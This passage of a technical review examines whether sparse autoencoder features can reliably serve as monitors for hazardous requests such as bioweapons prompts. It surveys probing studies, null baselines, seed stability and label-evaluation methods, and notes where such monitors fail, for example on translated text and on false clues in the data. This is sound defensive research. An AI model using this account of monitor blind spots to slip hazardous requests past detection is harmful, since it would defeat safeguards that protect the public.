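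The features were most useful for finding a fault in the data. One feature, which fired on text about the formatting of academic publications, had a large negative weight, so the classifier treated it as a sign of harmlessness, although such formatting has little to do with danger. In three of the synthetic sets, the feature fired on 10 to 15% of the prompts, most of them harmless. When the researchers removed it and retrained the classifier, performance dropped on most of the synthetic sets but stayed the same on the human-written one, as we would expect if the link between academic formatting and harmlessness was an accident of how the synthetic prompts were made. This link weakened both classifiers, including the one that used only raw activations.

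Both classifiers had learned the same false clue, but the researchers could see it in the first because they could look up what each feature fires on. They also trained small decision trees on the features. One simplified tree used only three features, one that fired on mentions of dangerous pathogens and two that fired on narrower technical subjects. That tree is easy to follow, but the trees were less accurate than the logistic classifiers.

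### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether features have an advantage more generally. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another, so the tasks bear on hazards only indirectly. The main experiments used last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the researchers repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

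Each SAE probe was a logistic classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. The researchers compared these probes with five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and tried ten settings for each. To measure how much someone who already has those five would gain by adding SAE probes, they picked the method with the best validation score for each task and recorded its score on separate test data.

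Suppose the best raw-activation method scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. A researcher who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe and scores 0.01 lower on the test data. Choosing by test score would hide such losses and make lucky wins look real. Kantamneni and Engels at first chose by test score. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAE probes seemed to be winning on some very noisy datasets until they switched to validation scores.

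With up to 1,024 training examples per task, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected features to help more when training data was poor, because a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. They tried as few as two training examples, class splits as uneven as 5% and 95%, and wrong labels on up to half the examples. The SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

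On eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translation, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. A feature for a dangerous pathogen could fail in the same way, and tests in English alone would not reveal it.

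This seems to conflict with Bricken and colleagues' result on converted prompts. But the living-room result concerns one feature, while their classifier could combine many, some of which may have worked across languages. Their SAE was also trained on far more text from the relevant domain.

Pooling may explain more of the disagreement. Bricken and colleagues applied maximum pooling to each dimension of the raw activations, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly. On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues used maximum pooling for the SAE probes and then attention pooling for the raw-activation probes.

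| Comparison | Share of datasets where SAE probes won |
|---|---|
| Last-token SAE probes against last-token rivals | 2.2% |
| Maximum-pooled SAE probes against last-token rivals | 19.6% |
| Each side free to choose last-token or pooled probes | 8.7% |

In the first two rows, pooling appears to give a ninefold improvement, but more than half of those wins disappeared when the competing methods could also use every token. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that Bricken and colleagues' data might belong to the small group of datasets where SAEs do win, but they couldn't check because they didn't have access to it.

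A reader's comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objects that the experiment used layer 20 for every task because the raw-activation methods did best there. A concept might have a clean feature at layer 12 and only a scattered representation at layer 20, which would hurt a probe with a few features more than one that can combine every dimension. This is a fair reason to question the size of the gap, and someone testing a hazard feature can address it by using validation data to select the best layer for each method.

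### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test that is closer to monitoring. They tried to detect whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B IT had harmful intent, regardless of its subject or whether the model refused. Their training data combined harmful prompts from HarmBench, a collection for testing safeguards, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

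They also wrote variants to make the task harder. Some disguised a harmful request, and others made alarming text harmless, for example by asking only how many words it contained. They trained on 4,046 prompts and held out 3,850 for testing, which came from different sources and used different kinds of disguise.

A linear probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 features fit the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, where the researchers had expected them to do better.

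They also trained the SAE further on the chat model's own conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. Adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training text made no significant difference, which suggests that more domain text may not produce a hazard feature.

Another experiment suggests that the SAE discards information needed to detect hazard in unfamiliar prompts. The researchers trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the public SAE, this lowered AUROC by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts but by less than 0.002 on familiar ones, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed the loss.

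Smith and colleagues offer several possible explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary, because people define it by their own values. The SAE may also have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Accidental clues can also have their own features, so a probe limited to a few features can still rely on them.

Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 can raise mostly false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, and the scores of harmful and harmless prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts would raise about 11 false alarms for every correct one. The test also covered harm of all kinds, so it didn't measure how well a probe would separate a dangerous biology question from a legitimate one.

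The SAE also helped the researchers find a flaw in the data used to train the linear probe. Among the features that best separated the harmful training examples from the ordinary ones, they found one that seemed to detect question marks. The ordinary data included questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. The researchers corrected this and other differences in format before running the comparison. They think the linear probe would otherwise have learned these differences and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

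Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and other disappointing ones on classification, unlearning and changing a model's behaviour. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, particularly for investigating puzzling behaviour.

### Discovery and detection

In the comments on that report, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment doesn't really test SAEs. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts may not generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for example by removing those that are clearly irrelevant.

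Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model to rank features by relevance. On two of three tasks, keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised AUROC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 and 0.052. But the switch to unfamiliar text had lowered AUROC by much more than that, so irrelevant features were not the main cause of the drop.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs more broadly in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance and tries to detect it or act on it, while in the successful uses the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. For example, a researcher who wants to find out what makes readers click on a headline can take the thousands of candidates an SAE offers and keep the ones that predict clicks.

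Unreliable features do less harm in this kind of work. Once a feature suggests that headlines about protest get more clicks, the researcher can label headlines for protest directly and test whether they do, even if the feature missed half of them. A monitor has no second check unless somebody adds one, so any hazardous request the feature misses gets through.

This defence gives little support to using SAEs to detect hazards, because a question like "Does this prompt ask for help with a biological weapon?" names its concept in advance, and SAEs have done badly on that kind of task. Peng and colleagues explain that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a detector built on it starts at a disadvantage. They also summarise an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2025) with 500 known concepts in Gemma-2-2B, where four other methods beat the SAE, including logistic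 regression and asking a language model. Peng and colleagues don't rule out better results on known concepts, and cite some recent progress, but their main argument supports using SAEs to find out what a monitor should look for, then building the monitor some other way.

For example, a researcher could use an SAE to find that academic formatting is a false clue to whether a prompt is harmful, add harmful prompts with that formatting and harmless ones without it, then train a linear probe on the corrected data. The same search might reveal kinds of hazardous request that the training examples lack.

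Simpler methods can also make the same discoveries as SAEs. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, telling human from AI-written text, an SAE feature that fired mostly on punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. They found that AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. They later reached the same conclusion without an SAE, by running a logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, where punctuation scored highest. Kantamneni and Engels say that the SAE was still considerably easier to use, since labels and example texts were already available online. They also think the probe would miss a false clue that was only the second or third most important, because it gives one combined score.

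Marks suggests that SAE features could also help when no labelled data separates the concept of interest from another that always accompanies it, because a person who can read the features may be able to separate the two by hand. One commenter doubted that this would come up in practice, because researchers could usually put the same effort into making better data. In biology they may not be able to, because the most informative examples would be dangerous to write. But separating the concepts by hand only works if the SAE has separate features for the hazard and its subject matter, and the results on harmful intent give little reason to assume that it does.

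### Single neurons

The model's own neurons are another baseline for judging an SAE. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, which computes thousands of numbers, called neuron activations, for each token before adding its output to the residual stream. A researcher can search these activations for signs of hazard without training anything or introducing reconstruction error.

Most SAE researchers have treated neurons as a weak alternative to features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues considered neurons the next best tool for finding false clues in data, but less specific and harder to interpret than features. That ranking is now less certain because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's. The paper studies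 how models carry out computations, so its result doesn't show whether neurons detect hazards well.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to extracts published by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. (A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is a pole.) He says another 7% or so have two related functions and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

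Cammarata thinks that neurons seem to mix concepts because their meanings expand to related concepts. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, superposition explains much less of this apparent mixing than researchers thought, which weakens one of the main reasons for training SAEs.

His results for GPT-2 XL, an older model, depend heavily on method. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the increase. Because the model is the same, the tools or the standard for "interpretable" must have changed. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures, often cited as a jump, aren't comparable.

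Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on both of the negative studies above, is unconvinced. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that some of its examples still seem to mix concepts. He also worries that a partial explanation of each neuron wouldn't show what several neurons do together. Cammarata himself calls the Qwen3-32B figures preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

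For hazard detection, the practical response is to include neurons in the comparison, chosen from the same texts and by the same rule as the features, with the same protection against chance results. Nanda's complaint about loose definitions matters more for a monitor than for a general theory of neurons. A neuron that responds mainly to dangerous pathogens might also respond to computer viruses and disaster films. It could still count as having one main function, but a monitor that used it would raise false alarms on both.

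## Would a random or retrained dictionary pass the same tests?

A feature can separate hazardous from harmless text on held-out documents even if training the SAE contributed almost nothing, because a large enough dictionary will probably contain some feature that does. A null test measures this effect by repeating the test on features that training could not have influenced. If they score as well, the trained feature's score is not evidence of learning.

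Suppose the best "bioweapons" feature in an SAE has an AUROC of 0.85. A researcher makes a dictionary of the same size from random directions, chooses its best feature by the same rule, and gets 0.84. The SAE may still have found a bioweapons concept in the model, but the 0.85 is not evidence that it did. If the random dictionary had reached only 0.60, most of the separation would have come from training.

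### SAEBench and the three frozen baselines

Many of the scores that researchers report for SAEs come from SAEBench, a suite of tests by Karvonen and colleagues. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe eight of its measures:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well from the SAE's reconstructions? |
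| Sparse probing | Can one feature, or a few, identify a given concept? |
| Absorption | Do other features take over part of a concept's main feature? |
| Automated interpretation | Does a written label predict when the feature fires? |
| Spurious correlation removal | Does deleting a few features remove a false clue from a classifier? |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does deleting one class's features leave other classes alone? |
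| RAVEL | Can an edit change one fact about a thing and leave its other facts alone? |
| Unlearning | Does suppressing features remove knowledge of one domain only? |

Only the unlearning measure, which Ghosh and colleagues credit to Farrell and colleagues, comes close to hazardous content. The sparse probing tasks cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics.

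Korznikov and colleagues, who found in a synthetic test that most SAE designs recovered few of the known features, also ran null tests on real models. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three frozen baselines. In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions are random and fixed, so training affects when each feature fires but not its direction. In the frozen encoder, random, fixed encoder weights determine which text each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the firing threshold and the decoder. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

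They used 500 million tokens of web text, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
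| Sparse probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline did about as well as the trained SAE on all of them. In sparse probing, the frozen decoder scored 0.69 against the trained SAE's 0.72. In causal editing, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 against 0.72. For interpretability, the paper reports 0.87 against 0.90. The 0.87 appears to be the soft-frozen decoder's score, though the main text gives it as 0.88.

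Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is a little strong. Across both models, their trained SAEs were significantly better than frozen ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so some of the other gaps may also be real but too small to detect.

Some of the causal editing scores are also weak evidence about either kind of SAE. RAVEL averages one score for changing the intended fact, such as the country Paris is in, and another for preserving other facts, such as the language people speak there. An edit that does nothing should score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One Llama baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, compared with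 0.527 for the trained SAE. The layer 12 scores are more informative because trained SAEs scored well above 0.5 there.

### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder keeps each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which still allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. A feature that starts at right angles to a concept can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that almost certainly no feature can turn far enough to point exactly at a given concept, but pointing partly at it may be enough to pass these tests.

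They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, under which the same feature could reach only 0.31. The causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the single-feature probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64. So the soft-frozen decoder's freedom to move explains part of its success, but apparently not most of it.

The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for detecting hazardous requests, because a monitor uses only the encoder and both decoder baselines have a fully trained one. At layer 12, the frozen encoder's best single features scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Random encoder weights therefore gave about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the dictionary's size, since some of its tens of thousands of features will fit a concept by chance. They present their findings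 as a criticism of the tests and leave open whether SAEs learn meaningful features.

### SAEs trained on random models

Another null test randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then labeled 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the labels predicted the random models' features about as well as the trained models'.

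A random model has learned nothing about the world, but it starts from the same vector whenever it processes a given token. Its layers preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find a feature for the token. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fired on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the feature labels did little better than chance.

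In the trained models' later layers, features fired on a wider range of tokens, and some did so while still fitting their labels, whereas the random models' features still fired on only one or a few tokens. The average label score did not reflect this difference, and Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. They also note that earlier studies of one-layer language models and of chess models found clear gaps between trained and random versions. In their own results, the gap was smaller for larger models.

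A feature that seems to represent a biological hazard may only fire on the name of a pathogen. Such a feature could exist in a model that has learned no biology, and it would still separate WMDP's biology forget corpus from WikiText. A researcher can check for this by training an SAE on a randomized copy of the model and repeating the feature selection. If the new SAE's best feature separates the texts equally well, the original result may reflect only vocabulary.

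### Matching features between dictionaries

If an SAE finds real concepts in a model, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them too. Checking this requires pairing up the features, because the second SAE will store them in a different order. Suppose two SAEs have three features each, with these cosine similarities between their decoder directions:

| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 | Feature B3 |
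|---|---|---|---|
| "Pathogen" | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "Laboratory" | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| "Vaccine" | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Matching each feature to its nearest counterpart assigns both "pathogen" and "laboratory" to B1. One-to-one matching instead finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs "pathogen" with B1, "laboratory" with B2 and "vaccine" with B3, for a total of 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 2.10. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possibility. Because it pairs every feature, even when the similarity is low, researchers also set a minimum similarity, often 0.7. With that minimum, "vaccine" has no match.

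### Different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched features across each pair twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

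Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with different seeds on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Each had about 33,000 features, and the two shared only 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

Most of the rarest features were not shared between retrained dictionaries, which is a problem for hazardous concepts because their features may also be rare. Wider dictionaries also had less overlap, although researchers use them partly to capture rare concepts. Longer training increased the overlap, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs.

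A feature can have an accurate label and still not appear in another run. One unshared feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 at predicting this. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. The unshared feature describes a real pattern in the text, so each SAE may find a different selection of the available patterns. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

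Researchers who rely on public SAEs should check how the SAEs' seeds were set. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them may come partly from the shared seed.

### Different amounts of data

Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, these percentages of features matched the reference:

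| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction changed little over the same range, with a modest gap at 5 million tokens that had nearly closed by 25 million. Sparse probing also stayed close to the reference, and automated interpretation scores sometimes fell as the data increased. A researcher who checked only these measures would think the small SAEs were fully trained, even though most of their features still differed from the reference.

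In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the 5-million-token feature fired on medical topics such as cancer and disease research, while its partner in the reference fired on mathematical expressions and code. A "disease" feature from an SAE trained on a small biology corpus could be just as temporary.

The match rates may be too high. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). That would be extremely unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less. The paper also leaves unclear whether the smaller runs had fewer training steps, so the improvement may come partly from longer training.

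### Unstable features in stable subspaces

When a feature doesn't reappear in a second SAE, that SAE may have missed the concept, or it may have divided the same region of the activation space differently. Suppose one SAE has three features pointing along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has features along (2, 2, −1), (2, −1, 2) and (−1, 2, 2), each scaled to length 1. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and the three features in each set add up to (1, 1, 1). The sets aren't fully interchangeable, because feature activations can't be negative and the second set would need a negative one to represent (1, 0, 0).

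In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because the dictionaries were narrower (16,384 features) and a match required only similar decoder directions.

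The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Deleting them did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But together, the unstable features spanned a similar space from run to run.

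So when a hazard feature fails to reappear, a group of features might still carry the same information in every run. The evidence is weak for any particular concept, however, because the shared region is large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features filled about 60% of the available dimensions. If only the group carries the information, it would be a mistake to monitor or label one member as "the bioweapons feature".

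Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from features that had appeared in many runs. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. This method could be a problem for hazardous concepts, because it might leave out a rare but useful feature.

### When do two features count as the same?

Two features with similar decoder directions do not necessarily fire on the same text. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features with identical directions can never fire together, and that two features that always fire together can have directions at right angles. For example, two SAEs might each have a feature with the same "pathogen" direction, one firing only on English text and the other only on French. They would count as the same feature in a comparison of decoder directions,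 but a monitor built on one would miss everything the other detects.

The activation similarity of two features avoids this problem:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{average of } h_1h_2}{\sqrt{\text{average of } h_1^2 \times \text{average of } h_2^2}}$$

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the two features' activations on the same token. If one feature has activations of 2, 2, 0 and 0 on four tokens and the other has 2, 0, 0 and 0, the similarity is 1 / √(2 × 1) = 0.71. Suvorikova and colleagues also define a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each feature is removed.

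The measured similarity between two features' activations depends on the documents used. Two features might activate similarly on news reports about disease but differently on dangerous requests, so the comparison should use the kinds of text that the feature is supposed to distinguish. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs with different seeds on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a small model trained on children's stories. Features that supplied 10% of the total squared activation accounted for 28 to 40% of the mismatch between SAEs. Features that fire rarely or weakly therefore contributed disproportionately to the mismatch, and a hazard feature is likely to be one of them.

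### Shuffled labels

Frozen baselines and new seeds test the dictionary, while shuffling the labels tests how a feature was selected from it and requires no new SAE. With the 23 benign and 22 hazard-adjacent prompts from *BioRefusalAudit*, a researcher puts the 45 labels in random order, repeats the whole search for the best feature, and records its score. If 20 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the *p*-value is (20 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.021. This calculation accounts for the size of the dictionary, because every shuffle searches all of it, and for features that fire together, because the activations never change.

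The shuffle must preserve how the texts are grouped. Passages from the same paper should share a label. If the texts are in matched pairs, such as a dangerous and a harmless question about the same virus, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. Four pairs allow only 16 arrangements, so the *p*-value can't fall below 1/16, or about 0.06. Five pairs lower the minimum to about 0.03.

Shuffling can rule out chance, but a feature for biology in general can still pass unless the harmless texts share the subject.

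### A protocol for a hazard feature

These checks can be combined into one procedure, with the selection rule, the threshold and the held-out documents fixed in advance.

1. Train the SAE with at least five seeds. In each one, repeat the selection from the beginning, and also look for the original feature's closest match. Compare decoder directions, then compare activations on hazardous text and on harmless text about the same subject.
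2. Train the three frozen baselines on the same data, with as many features as the real SAE, and give them the same selection procedure.
3. Repeat the selection on the original SAE with shuffled labels, at least several hundred times.
4. If the feature might be tracking particular words, repeat the selection on an SAE trained on a randomized copy of the model.

Training these comparison dictionaries takes modest compute for a small model. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for each SAE, so training five seeds and three baselines would take about four days.

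Suppose the chosen feature has an AUROC of 0.85 on held-out text. Features chosen with other seeds score between 0.83 and 0.87, and shuffled labels almost never produce a comparable result on the selection data. However, the best feature from an encoder frozen at random weights scores 0.84. The separation is real and repeatable, and a monitor could use the chosen feature if it also beat a linear probe. But the researcher would have no grounds for saying that the SAE had discovered the model's own concept of a biological weapon, because random encoder weights separate the text almost as well.

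If the frozen baselines score only 0.60 but the original feature has no match in SAEs trained with other seeds, those SAEs may still have different features that detect the same hazardous texts. In that case, the detection is repeatable even though the feature is not. If they have no such features, the researcher should not expect another training run to reproduce the result.

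## Does the feature mean what its label says?

A feature can reappear in every training run, beat every random baseline and still have the wrong label. This happened in *BioRefusalAudit*. DeLeeuw used Neuronpedia to look up the features that best separated the tiers, and many of them encoded generic technical and governance vocabulary.

The prompts probably explain this. One dual-use prompt asks for a briefing to a fictional biosafety committee on the criteria for approving high-consequence research, so words about committees and approval could separate the tiers as well as words about pathogens. DeLeeuw doesn't count the mislabelled features, but concludes that the project's divergence score may partly reflect vocabulary.

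Looking up a feature's examples takes minutes. A fuller check has five steps: reading examples at every activation strength, writing a label, testing whether the label predicts when the feature fires on unseen text, writing new text that fits the label, and trying text that almost fits it.

### Reading examples of every strength

People usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, but those texts can be unrepresentative. For example, a feature might fire on 1,000 passages in a corpus, at strength 10 on 50 passages about biological weapons and at strength 1 on 950 about ordinary laboratory work. Someone who read only the top 20 passages would probably label the feature "bioweapons", which is wrong for 95% of the passages it fires on.

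Some researchers add importance-weighted examples, drawn with probability proportional to activation. Here about a third of the draws would come from the 50 strong passages (500 / 1,450), so a reader would see the laboratory passages but underestimate how common they are. Drawing equal numbers of examples from several bands of activation strength shows where the meaning changes. If it changes at about 5, the label "bioweapons" might be fair for activations above 5, and anyone who uses it should state that threshold.

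### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open, automated pipeline for labeling features at scale. One language model, the explainer, writes a label from example texts. Another, the scorer, uses the label to predict when the feature fires on other texts.

In simulation, an older scoring method, the scorer predicts the feature's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The pipeline uses two scores that take less compute, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, the scorer sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a typical fuzzing test with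 70 texts, seven from each of ten bands of activation strength. In each band, five texts are marked correctly and two incorrectly.

Fuzzing can catch errors that detection misses. If a feature fires on the word "committee" in documents about biosafety, an explainer might label it "biosafety research". Detection would give this label a good score, because the documents that activate the feature are about biosafety and most other documents aren't. In fuzzing, the scorer would look for marks on words like "pathogen" and get many answers wrong. But fuzzing uses only texts that activate the feature, so it can't measure how many texts fit the label but don't activate the feature.

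The cheaper scores made it affordable to label features at scale. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that the models' labels were similar to those written by people. However, the scores are only a rough substitute for simulation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.61 between the two.

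### What a high score can hide

A label's score depends heavily on the texts used to test it. For each feature, *SAEBench* (2025) uses 14 sequences of web text: two with the highest activations, two importance-weighted and ten random. If none of the random sequences activates the feature, a scorer that always predicts that the feature is inactive is right on 10 of the 14 (71%). The random sequences will also rarely include harmless biology, so the labels "biology" and "bioweapons" could get the same score for the same feature.

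Scorers can also succeed without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored test snippets for features of GPT-2 small. The strongest activation tends to sit near the middle of these snippets, so a scorer can do well by guessing the middle. For 44 of 49 features, simulation scores were higher on these snippets than on text cut at random positions, though some of the difference may come from the snippets' length and content. On the randomly cut text, scores averaged 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features, so the labels did carry information. A shuffled-label control is an easy way to check this for a hazard feature.

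Pipeline choices dominate the variance in these scores, according to the full title of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin reran SAEBench's measures on a fixed SAE with new random seeds and found more noise than the field had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries scored almost as well as trained ones, so a good average score is weak evidence that training helped.

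Features can also be evaluated without labels, which removes the explainer's influence. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes intruder detection, in which a judge looks for the one text in a group that doesn't activate the feature. This tests whether the activating texts have something in common but doesn't identify it, so a claim that the feature represents a hazardous concept still needs a label.

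### Precision and recall for a label

These made-up counts are for a feature labelled "bioweapons", tested on 200 held-out texts that an expert has sorted:

| Kind of text | Texts | Texts on which the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| About biological weapons | 40 | 30 |
| Harmless biology about the same pathogens | 60 | 19 |
| Random web text | 100 | 1 |

The feature fires on 50 texts, and 30 of them fit the label, so its precision is 30/50 = 60%. It fires on 30 of the 40 texts that fit, so its recall is 30/40 = 75%. Without the harmless biology texts, precision would be 30/31 = 97%, and the label would look nearly perfect. Because precision depends on the mix of texts, neither precision figure predicts what share of alarms would be correct in real traffic.

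Precision and recall can swap meanings between papers. For a monitor, the feature's firing is the prediction and the expert's judgement is the truth, as in the calculation above. In detection, the label is the prediction and the feature's firing is the truth, so the label's precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A reader who wants to know how many hazardous texts a feature misses needs to check which definition a paper uses.

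### Writing new text that fits

A corpus may not include every kind of text that a label covers, so researchers also test features on newly written text. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model write text from a feature's label and measures how reliably that text activates the feature. If the text doesn't reliably activate the feature, either the label is wrong or the feature is unreliable, and this test doesn't show which.

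Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided the problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving out the label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a feature, with the activating tokens marked, and had it write ten new passages with the properties those passages share. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think some labels were too general.

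They applied this to an SAE with a million features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But 1,347 features had an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9, which means at most one mistake on SAEBench's 14 sequences, and 82 of them (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Those 82 features failed to activate on at least half of the new text that should have activated them, and 23 of them had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

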